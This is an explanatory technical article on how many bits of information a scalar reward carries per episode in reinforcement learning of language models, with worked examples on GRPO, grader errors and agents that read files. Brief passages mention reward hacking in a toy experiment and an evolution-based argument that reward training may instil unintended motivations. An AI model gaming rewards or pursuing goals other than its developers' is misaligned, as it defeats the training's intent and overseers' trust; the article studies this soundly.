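# Information per Episode in Reinforcement Learning from Scalar Rewards

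## How a model learns from text and how it learns from rewards

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on existing text, which provides a correction for every word or part of a word the model predicts. Later they train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is often only a pass or fail, and it may come after the model has written thousands of words. Information per episode is how much the score for one attempt, or episode, can convey about how the model should behave.

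### One sentence, predicted

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Ord estimates that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters.

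Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives "I really like", and the training program looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. If the probability was 5 percent, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50 percent it would be 0.69, and at 100 percent it would be zero. Averaging the loss over all the tokens of a text gives the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

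The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At the model's output, the correction pushes the score for "chocolate" up in proportion to 0.95, which is one minus the probability the model gave it, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The model can learn "chocolate" without first producing it by chance, because the text supplies the word.

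Developers follow this loss closely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure of progress and publishes OpenAI's own record. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the right token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. OpenAI measured the loss on code it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Losses from different companies are not directly comparable because they depend on the data and on how a model cuts text into tokens, as Mowshowitz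 (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### One problem, attempted eight times

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. Shuffled symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10 so that the model can't rely on sums it already knows, and all results wrap round at 11, as hours do at 12. In one puzzle, the prompt gives the symbols, then asks for the result of starting from e10, adding e2 and e8, and multiplying by e5. In ordinary numbers, 7 plus 3 is 10; 10 plus 10 is 20, which wraps to 9; and 9 times 4 is 36, which wraps to 3. The answer is e2, the symbol for 3.

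The model writes eight attempts at the puzzle, choosing each token with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is called an episode or rollout. A program gives the attempt 1 if its last symbol matches e2 and 0 if it doesn't. This single number at the end is the outcome reward.

If three of eight attempts at a task succeed, the pass rate, which is the probability that an episode on this task succeeds, is about 0.375. GRPO, the training method in this experiment, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is called the advantage, and here it is 0.625 for the successes and -0.375 for the failures. The update makes all the tokens of an attempt more or less likely, depending on the sign and size of its advantage. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the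 rewards contribute nothing to the update.

The reward depends only on the last symbol. An attempt that adds and multiplies wrongly but still ends on e2 earns the same 1 as a flawless one, and the update makes its mistakes more likely along with everything else it wrote. A blind guess among the eleven symbols succeeds one time in eleven. An attempt that goes wrong only in its final line gets 0, and the update makes its good lines less likely too.

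Krishnamurthy and colleagues had first taught the model by supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, here 2,048 puzzles with worked solutions. This works just as pretraining does, with a loss at every token. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), lightly simplified, training on a text of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on maximises

E[ Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ]

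where E is the average over the training texts and the sum has one term for each token. Reinforcement learning maximises

E[ R(x, y) ]

where x is a prompt, y is an attempt that the model itself has written, and R is the reward. However long y is, R is one number. The puzzle takes only a few lines. But Ord notes that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, ran to as many as 32,000 tokens, and guesses at a million or more for tasks that would take a skilled person an hour or two.

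### Measuring information with coins

Information theory measures the information in a message by how much uncertainty the message removes. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries a surprise of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and tails carries −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy, and the general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible results. A pass-or-fail reward is like this coin, with the pass rate as the chance of heads, so it can carry at most one bit on average. The loss on "chocolate" is also surprise, but measured in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the loss of 3.0 nats is 4.3 bits.

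Mutual information measures how much a result reveals about something else, which entropy alone does not. Suppose someone draws either the fair coin or the biased one at random, tosses it once and reports the result. Heads comes up 70 percent of the time, so the report has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A listener who already knew which coin was drawn would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss for the fair coin and 0.47 bits for the biased one, or 0.73 bits on average. The remaining 0.15 bits are the mutual information between the toss and the identity of the coin. In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left in Y once X is known.

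The reward on a puzzle is like the reported toss. What we want to learn from it, such as whether one way of solving puzzles is better than another, is like the identity of the coin. Some passes are lucky and some failures are unlucky, so the reward gives less than one bit of information about what we want to learn.

Another measure, KL divergence, gives the distance between two sets of probabilities. The worked solutions in the puzzle experiment came in two styles, one applying the operations in order and the other working backwards from the end. If reinforcement learning takes a model from working forwards half the time to 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. This is the average of the logarithm of each style's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities.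 Going from 90 percent back to half gives 0.74 bits, so the direction matters. Developers use KL divergence to see how far training has moved a model, and often penalize it to limit that movement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues included a small KL penalty in their training.

The loss on real text equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the text's probabilities from the model's. Training can shrink the divergence but not the entropy, so the loss never reaches zero. For example, nobody can predict with certainty that the next word after "I really like" will be "chocolate".

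### The order of training in 2026

A new model begins with random parameters. Pretraining on a very large body of text turns it into what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a base model, which continues text well but is not yet much use for practical tasks. (Researchers also use "base model" for whatever model a reinforcement learning run starts from.) Pretraining uses most of the training text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining for an open model with 16 billion parameters, compared with about 100 billion for the mid-training that followed.

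Mid-training is the newest regular stage of training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now include it, and they describe a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA. About two fifths of the data is code changes from public projects, with the discussion around them. A fifth is whole code repositories, another fifth is repeated pretraining data, and a tenth is records of agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Mid-training used about 150 billion tokens for Kimi-Dev and about 1.55 trillion for GLM-5. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but NVIDIA's recipe leaves the tools' replies out of the loss.

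*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that mid-training exists to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking and backtracking, not to teach new knowledge. NVIDIA's results suggest that it does more. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training and identical fine-tuning, a model's score on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.7 to 64.5 percent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in three tries rose from 72.2 to 75.0 percent. Both gains came without any reinforcement learning.

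Supervised fine-tuning comes next and teaches the model the form of a good answer before rewards shape the content. Singhal and colleagues found in their own training, as others had, that a very long fine-tuning stage can reduce what reinforcement learning adds later, so developers have a reason to keep it short. Many developers also tune the model on comparisons between answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists this method, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three methods of post-training, which is the training done after the base model is built.

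The next stage is reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers and on agentic tasks. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) describes it as the main way to build agents that can carry out long tasks. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K3 by agentic reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes, which are small virtual machines isolated from one another. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. The second round of fine-tuning used rejection sampling, which means sampling many attempts, keeping the successful ones and fine-tuning on them.

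Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss reflects none of this later work. Its effects can still be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three Anthropic models that had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's curve that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training, because the loss barely moved in the almost three years between them. However, post-training includes fine-tuning as well as learning from rewards, and these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

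### Why the count matters

An old argument about AI risk compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced people who want sugar, friendship and status and rarely think about their genes. Training an AI for a high score might likewise produce an AI that wants something other than what its developers intended. Some argue that evolution is a poor guide because gradient descent corrects every parameter, while selection acts only through which organisms survive and reproduce. Outcome rewards seem to bring back a similar limit. The update still changes every parameter, but a single number sets the direction for thousands of tokens, and whatever that number doesn't determine depends on the model's earlier training and on chance. A low number of bits per episode is not reassuring by itself, because one bit is enough to tip a model between two dispositions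 it already has.

Anyone judging a particular training run can ask, in this order:

1. How long are the episodes, and how often do they succeed? How many bits could the rewards have carried at most?
2. What does the update do with a reward, and which tokens does it make likelier?
3. How much of the model has to change to produce the gain?
4. What share of the computing went into reinforcement learning, and what share of the information came from it?
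5. Could the base model already do the task, given enough attempts?
6. Which motivations would have earned a high score? (A motivation is a pattern in a model that favours actions it expects to lead to a particular result.)
7. What else did the successful episodes have in common, besides the things that made them succeed?
8. Was there feedback to be had that carries more than pass or fail?
9. How does the rate of information compare with the rate at which natural selection gathers it?
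10. How far, then, does the comparison with evolution hold for this run?

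## Counting the bits in one episode

In September 2025, people began to argue publicly about how much a model can learn from the rewards in a training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Thinking Machines study led by John Schulman, examined why training a small set of added parameters can work as well as training a whole model. It attributed this partly to the parameters having little information to store in reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, provide a roughly fixed number of bits per episode, whereas the number from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens in the episode.

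If each attempt supplies at most one bit, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, which supply at most 5.3 million bits. Most attempts supply well under one bit. The one-bit limit also rests on an assumption that fails for agents.

### Why a pass or fail carries at most one bit

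Let S be the thing we don't know, such as the correct symbol in the arithmetic puzzle. The model writes an attempt y, the grader returns a reward R of 1 or 0, and the training program calculates an update G from the two. The claim is that G reveals at most one bit about S, on average:

I(S; G) ≤ I(S; y, R) = I(S; y) + I(S; R | y) = I(S; R | y) ≤ H(R | y) ≤ H(R) = H(p) ≤ 1

The first step is to apply the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that no calculation on a message can add information about the message's subject. The training program gets information about S only through y and R, so G can't contain more information about S than y and R do together.

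The second step splits that information into the part that comes from the attempt and the part the reward adds once the attempt is known. The first part, I(S; y), is zero because, given the model's parameters and the prompt, the tokens depend only on random draws, which we assume are independent of S.

That leaves the reward, which can't reveal more than its own entropy. At a pass rate of p, this is

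H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) reaches its maximum of one bit only at p = 0.5.

The proof holds for any S, such as the answer to the puzzle or whether working forwards succeeds more often than working backwards. It is somewhat odd to call the puzzle's answer unknown, since it follows from the prompt, and someone who could calculate perfectly would learn nothing from the grader. The bits measure how much someone who knows the model and the prompt, but hasn't worked out the answer, learns from the reward.

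The update carries only one bit from the reward, even though it contains a number for every parameter, perhaps billions of them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed this apparent contradiction in the 2025 exchange. Before the grader runs, the training program could already calculate two complete updates, one to apply after a pass and one after a fail, so the reward only determines which one to apply. Each update also holds a great deal of information about which words the model happened to write, but that information came from the random draws. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, call this part noise because, without the reward, the attempts contain nothing that would help the model improve.

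The bound limits how much the update can reveal about S. It doesn't limit how far the parameters move, so a large learning rate can turn one lucky pass into a large change of behaviour. Some rewards carry much less information than the bound allows. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) used the mutual information between a policy's parameters and an episode's success to measure how easy a task is to learn. If nearly every setting of the parameters succeeds equally often, a success provides almost no information about which setting is better.

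### How the count depends on the pass rate

A correct example carries −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave that answer before seeing it. The two formulas give the same value at a pass rate of 50 percent and diverge quickly below it.

| Pass rate | Average bits from one reward | Bits in one correct example | Average attempts to find one by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
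| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 100,000 |

The last row roughly describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used these formulas to argue that reinforcement learning is useful only to a model that is already fairly good. Patel assumed that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. On that assumption, a pass or fail gives almost no information for nearly all of the training that turns an untrained model into a good one, and rewards become about as informative as examples only near the end.

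The weak part of the argument is the assumption that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes the same amount of compute. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows, and this assumption doesn't follow from them. But the argument doesn't need it, because a model facing a hard task usually starts with a low pass rate, however much compute it takes to raise it, and at low pass rates the rewards carry little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which disputes much of the pessimism about reinforcement learning, accepts this point and gives it as one reason for mid-training, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn anything from rewards.

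Rishabh Agarwal objected that one bit can't be the right count for a very rare success, because a pass that confirms a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than a pass that confirms a one-in-ten solution. It should, since the first carries 19.9 bits of surprise and the second 3.3. The one-bit bound applies to the average over passes and failures, so a single rare success can carry far more than one bit. At a pass rate of one in a million, the 19.9 bits arrive once in a million attempts and each failure carries next to nothing, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per episode.

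The same arithmetic applies to correct examples that a model finds itself. At a pass rate of 1 percent, a correct example is worth 6.6 bits but takes an average of 100 attempts to find, so it yields 0.066 bits per attempt. Failures supply the remaining 0.014 of the 0.08 bits in the table. An example written by a person seems much more informative because the person has already done the searching. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified class of language models in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Their method needs a number of rewards proportional to 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model gives to a correct response, and no method can do much better.

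A correct example carries at least as much information on average as a pass-or-fail reward, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out what the reward would have been. The two formulas can seem to contradict this. At a pass rate of 90 percent, they give 0.47 bits for a reward and 0.15 bits for a correct example. But the 0.47 bits is an average, while the 0.15 bits is only the surprise when the likely answer turns out to be right, and leaves out the times when an unlikely answer does. If there are only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong is the same as learning that the other is right, so both kinds of feedback carry 0.47 bits on average. With three answers at 50, 25 and 25 percent, being told the answer provides 1.5 bits on average, while a pass or fail on an answer drawn from the same probabilities provides 0.91. The gap widens as the number of possible answers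 grows. For a blind guess in the eleven-symbol puzzle, the correct answer provides 3.46 bits and the reward provides 0.44.

### What the other bits in an example are about

Schulman contrasted a fixed number of bits with a number that grows with the length of the episode. Ahmad Beirami replied that length doesn't belong in the comparison. By his count, a pass or fail gives at most one bit and a correct example gives log₂(1/p) bits, and neither formula contains the number of tokens.

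They are counting different things, and one line of algebra connects them. If y is a correct solution, the probability that the model writes it equals the probability that it writes some correct solution, times the probability of y among the correct ones. Taking logarithms,

−log₂ P(y) = −log₂ p − log₂ P(y | correct)

The left side is the total surprise of the text, which the loss in supervised fine-tuning adds up token by token. Suppose a worked solution has 1,000 tokens and the model's surprise averages one bit per token, for a total of 1,000 bits. If the model's pass rate is 1 percent, 6.6 of those bits come from the solution being correct. The other 993 come from which correct solution it is, including the order of its steps, its variable names and its phrasing.

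Some of those 993 bits may be valuable, since one correct solution can be clearer or more general than another. Many others describe details that don't matter, and the loss doesn't separate the two kinds. Morris and colleagues argue that rewards do. Over repeated attempts, features that help a solution succeed correlate with passes, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives this as its main explanation for why reinforcement learning works so well in practice, sometimes producing strong gains within ten updates. If each update used 512 episodes, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, ten updates provided at most 5,120 bits. The essay accepts that count and argues that so few bits suffice because they all concern success at the task. According to the essay, they would probably fall short when the change required is large,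 such as learning a language from nothing.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* overstates the case by calling the single bit "all signal". Lucky passes and unlucky failures are common, and the effects of an attempt's irrelevant features average out only over many attempts. The essay also acknowledges that bits differ in value, and gives the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of information worth little. No formula converts one kind of bit into the other. The open problems surveyed in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) include the question of when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer examples.

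### Several attempts at the same task

A group of K attempts at one task yields K rewards, which carry at most K bits, or K × H(p) at a known pass rate. The group also can't provide more information than the total uncertainty about the answer, and on some tasks this limit is much tighter. Eight blind guesses at the puzzle, at 0.44 bits each, would add up to 3.52 bits, but the answer is one of eleven symbols, so there are only 3.46 bits to learn.

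Counting the possible patterns of rewards gives the tighter bound. Suppose that exactly one final answer is correct and that a group of K attempts ends on M different answers. Attempts with the same answer get the same reward, so there are M + 1 possible patterns, one for each answer that could be correct and one for the case where none is. The rewards can therefore carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Since M is never more than K, the limit for any group is log₂(K + 1) bits, or 3.17 bits for eight attempts. For the puzzle, the exact figure is 3.03 bits if all eight guesses differ and 0.44 bits, the same as for a single guess, if they all end on the same symbol.

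In the mathematics run in *LoRA Without Regret*, 32 attempts at a problem with one correct answer carry at most log₂ 33, or 5.04 bits. The 10,000 problems therefore supplied at most about 50,000 bits, rather than the 320,000 obtained by counting one bit per attempt.

The ceiling of K bits is still right for tasks where each attempt can settle a separate question. Suppose a web service might accept any of eight date formats and, as far as anyone knows, each has an independent 50% chance of being accepted. Trying each format once yields eight bits. Programming tasks usually fall in between, because many different programs can pass the same tests but attempts by one model tend to share their mistakes.

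*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) calculates how many such checks a learner needs to find a single correct answer using checks alone. If all answers of k bits are equally likely, a learner that must never be wrong needs up to 2ᵏ − 1 checks, or 1,023 for a ten-bit answer. Ten would be enough if each check halved the possibilities and so gave the maximum of one bit. But each check tests only one complete answer, so the first will almost certainly fail and gives only about 0.01 bits. Yueksel also points out that the bit count leaves out the value of having an accepted answer, which the learner can now submit.

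GRPO discards some of the information in a group of answers. Eight different wrong answers to the puzzle narrow the possibilities from eleven to three, a gain of 1.87 bits. But all eight rewards are 0, so none of this information reaches the update. At a pass rate of one in eight, 34 percent of groups of eight are all passes or all failures.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to use the formula to get more information from each attempt. A group with four passes in eight has an entropy of 1.00 bits per attempt, against 0.81 for two or six passes and 0.54 for one or seven, so they steered uneven groups towards an even split. When only one or two of eight attempts at a task passed, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt, and when six or seven passed, it started from partway through a failed one. In software repair, a 14-billion-parameter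 model matched the ordinary method's best score of 27.4 percent in 66 hours instead of 133, and later reached 29.5 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268 to match the ordinary method's best score, and its own best was about the same.

These speed-ups are about what one would expect if informative rewards were scarce during training. They don't measure bits cleanly, because replaying the opening of an attempt also saves the time of generating it, and the restarts put the model in situations it might rarely reach by itself.

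### Partial credit and wrong grades

A grader that gives more than two scores can carry more than one bit. The ceiling is the logarithm of the number of scores, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a 32-bit number as the reward would raise it to 32 bits, though a model could probably extract only a few useful ones. The reward's entropy gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose a program's score is the number of tests it passes out of ten. Eleven scores allow up to 3.46 bits. But tests tend to stand or fall together, so perhaps half the programs pass none, 40 percent pass all ten, and the other 10 percent spread evenly over the nine scores between. The entropy is then 1.68 bits, or about half the ceiling. (Susan Zhang's contribution to the 2025 exchange was that the one-bit limit belongs to pass-or-fail grading of whole episodes and not to reinforcement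 learning as such, since a developer can also reward individual steps.)

Grader errors reduce the number of bits in an episode, and they can also make the rewards look more informative. An example is a task with a true pass rate of 10 percent and a grader that misjudges 10 percent of both good and bad attempts.

Of every 100 attempts, 10 are good and 90 are bad, and the grader passes 9 of each. The pass rate is therefore 18 percent, and half of the passes are mistakes. The reward's entropy is 0.68 bits, up from 0.47 with a perfect grader. But someone who knew which attempts were good would still have H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each verdict. Subtracting this leaves 0.21 bits of information per attempt about whether it was good, less than half of what a perfect grader gives.

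Grading errors remove a larger share of the information on harder tasks. With the same grader and a true pass rate of 1 percent, eleven of every twelve reported passes are mistakes, and the information drops from 0.08 to 0.025 bits. The information is highest at a true pass rate of 50 percent, but even there it is only 0.53 bits. This maximum is called the grader's capacity, and Yueksel proves that n verdicts can never supply more than n times the capacity.

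Real graders make mistakes. *DE-Venus* (2026), a paper on training with limited data, warns that both automatically built answer keys and existing annotations can be unreliable enough to cause harmful updates. Mistakes in practice can also be worse than those in the example above, which are random. If a grader always passes answers in a certain format, its verdicts may carry a full bit each, but much of that information will be about the grader's bias.

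### An experiment with one number to memorise

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the count with a small neural network that always received the same input and had to learn to output one target number between 1 and N. In supervised training, the network saw the target. With the second method, it was told only whether its guess was exactly right, and with the third, it got a reward based on the guess's distance from the target. The paper reports ten random starting points for each combination of method and size, and 60 runs in total, although three methods at three sizes would make 90.

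| Possible numbers | Episodes with the target shown | Episodes with pass or fail | Episodes with a distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | none finished within 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | none finished within 10,000 |

The author takes this as confirmation that supervised learning gets log₂ N bits per episode and reinforcement learning gets one. The results fit better if reinforcement learning gets less than one bit per episode, depending on how likely a guess is to be right. With 100 possible numbers, log₂ N is 6.6, so a full bit per guess would make supervised learning about 7 times faster, but it was 65 times faster. A first guess at one number in 100 carries H(0.01), or 0.08 bits, which predicts a ratio of about 82. The same calculation predicts 7 for ten numbers and about 430 for 500, where the experiment found 9.5 and 300. The agreement is rough,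 but it shows why the count has to include the pass rate.

Random guessing takes N guesses on average, even when guesses can repeat, and the network needed more pass-or-fail episodes than that at every size. The author also fits a curve in which the number of episodes grows as N to the power 0.89, and interprets the exponent as a sign that the network did slightly better than random search. But the exponent is below 1 because the network exceeded N by the largest proportion when N was small.

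The third condition shows the difference between the most a model could learn from a reward and what it actually learns. The distance reward carried more information than the pass-or-fail reward, but the network learned less from it. Knowing exactly how far a guess was from the target leaves at most two possible numbers, so an ideal learner would need at most three guesses. The network needed 7,004 episodes for ten numbers and never finished the larger problems. The author attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the network learned to collect partial credit for close guesses instead of finding the target.

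These results all come from a toy network learning a single fact. The task was also tried on a language model with a billion parameters, but only 3 of 120 runs converged, which the write-up attributes to poor settings.

### Agents that can look things up

The proof assumed that an attempt by itself reveals nothing about S. This is reasonable when a model answers from its own parameters, as in the puzzle. It fails when the model can read files, run programs or search the web, because text from outside then enters the episode, and that text may depend on S. The term I(S; y) is no longer zero:

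I(S; y, R) = I(S; y) + I(S; R | y)

The reward still contributes at most one bit, but the first term can be as large as the information in whatever the agent read.

Suppose an agent has to open a locked archive with an eight-digit code that is written in a note somewhere on the disk. There are 100 million possible codes, so the right one carries 26.6 bits. An agent that guesses blindly learns about 0.0000003 bits per attempt. An agent that searches the disk finds the note, types the eight digits, opens the archive and passes. The update then makes the tokens it wrote more likely, including the digits, so one successful episode can write about 27 bits into the weights.

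The reward contributes little of this information. It determines whether the update makes the digits more likely or less likely. A failed attempt that contained the code would also produce an update that depends on the code, but in the opposite direction. If every attempt in the group passes, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the update contains no information about the code.

Developers commonly leave tool output out of the loss, so the model doesn't train directly on the note. The one-bit limit still doesn't hold, because the agent typed the digits itself and those tokens stay in the loss. The excluded text also influences training, because the probability of each token the agent writes depends on everything it has read so far.

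Twenty-seven bits is also an upper limit, and a typical update would probably fall far short of it. An agent that can see the note copies the digits with near certainty, so the push on each digit, which is proportional to one minus its probability, is tiny. The update will mostly strengthen the agent's tendency to look for notes and copy from them. The agent should learn the digits themselves better if it types them with less confidence, for instance when the note is no longer in the text it can see, or if the same code comes up in thousands of episodes.

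The example is an inference from the proof, not an experimental result, but other work on reinforcement learning supports this way of counting information. The closest is Yueksel's analysis, which counts separately every input that depends on the unknown, so the total can't exceed what the verdicts supply plus what the learner got from other sources. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the information in an episode among the states the learner visits, its actions and its rewards. The learner in that paper knows the reward function in advance, so the rewards add nothing and all the information comes from the states. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes what a learner gains in an episode to the whole trajectory it observes. Both papers concern learners that keep and update explicit beliefs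 about their surroundings, so they show that an episode contains the information, but not how much of it a policy gradient moves into a language model's weights.

Writing on language models tends to omit the condition. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) repeats the claim that each episode provides only a fixed number of bits from the environment, without restricting it to models that can't look anything up. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the single reward as a bottleneck that hides the environment's state. That description is fair when a model submits one program and gets back a pass or fail, but it fits less well when an agent reads the error messages as it works, because the episode then contains much of the environment's state before the grader runs.

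To measure how much information the model gained from training in the archive case, a developer could delete the note afterward and count how often the model still types the right code.

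## Working out what an update does with a reward

A reward is one number, and an update has to turn it into a change for every parameter in the model. Nearly all the methods in use compute the parameter changes that would make an attempt more likely, then multiply them by a weight that depends on the reward. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weight and how often they collect new attempts.

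### From a reward to a gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y at some task, and R(y) for the reward. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

summed over every text the model could write. To raise J, the program needs its gradient ∇J. Nobody can add up a sum over all possible texts, but calculus offers a way round. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the number divided by the number itself, so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and

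∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The last expression is an average over the model's own attempts, so the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws an attempt, computes the direction that would make that attempt more likely, multiplies it by the reward and takes a step. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that it looks like supervised learning, except that the model wrote the examples. The derivation never differentiates R, so the grader can be a person or any program. Because log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, the reward gives every token the same weight.

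Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and therefore E[b ∇log π(y)] is zero. A well-chosen b makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO sets b to the group's average reward, and its standard version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards with a share p of successes, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) simplifies the resulting advantages to √((1−p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. With three successes in eight, those are 1.29 and −0.77. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight in absolute value, and the weights in a group add up to zero.

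### One update by hand

Suppose a model is asked to name a prime number between 8 and 14, and it answers 9 with probability 60 percent, 11 with 30 percent and 13 with 10 percent. Both 11 and 13 are right, so the pass rate is 40 percent. Suppose also that the model's only parameters are three scores, one for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to its score. As with "chocolate" in pretraining, the gradient for an answer raises that answer's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other answer's score by that other answer's probability.

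If the model samples 11 and gets a reward of 1, REINFORCE with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores for 9, 11 and 13 by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. The new probabilities are 32, 59 and 9 percent. Although 13 is also correct, it became less likely because the model happened to sample 11.

Using a group of attempts reduces the effect of that luck. Suppose ten attempts match the probabilities exactly, with six 9s, three 11s and one 13. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.22 and each failure a weight of −0.82. Averaged over the group, the scores for 9, 11 and 13 change by −0.49, +0.37 and +0.12, and their new probabilities are 40.2, 47.4 and 12.4 percent.

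Rejection sampling would throw away the six 9s and fine-tune on the other four attempts. This is a policy gradient update that gives successes a weight of 1 and failures 0, the same weights REINFORCE gives to pass-or-fail rewards. The only difference is that rejection sampling usually takes a longer step, because it averages over the successes alone.

| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | Change in the scores of 9, 11 and 13 | What it maximises |
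|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 | p |
| REINFORCE minus the group average | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 | p |
| GRPO | 1.22 | −0.82 | −0.49, +0.37, +0.12 | 2 arcsin √p |
| Rejection sampling, averaged over successes | 1 | 0 | −0.60, +0.45, +0.15 | ln p |

All four rows point in the same direction. In an ordinary group, the attempts don't match the probabilities exactly, so the methods' updates would point in somewhat different directions and agree only on average. The last column comes from Davis and Recht, who prove that each method climbs some increasing function of the pass rate (the entries for GRPO and rejection sampling are limits for large groups). On a single task, raising any of these functions means raising the pass rate, so the methods share the same objective.

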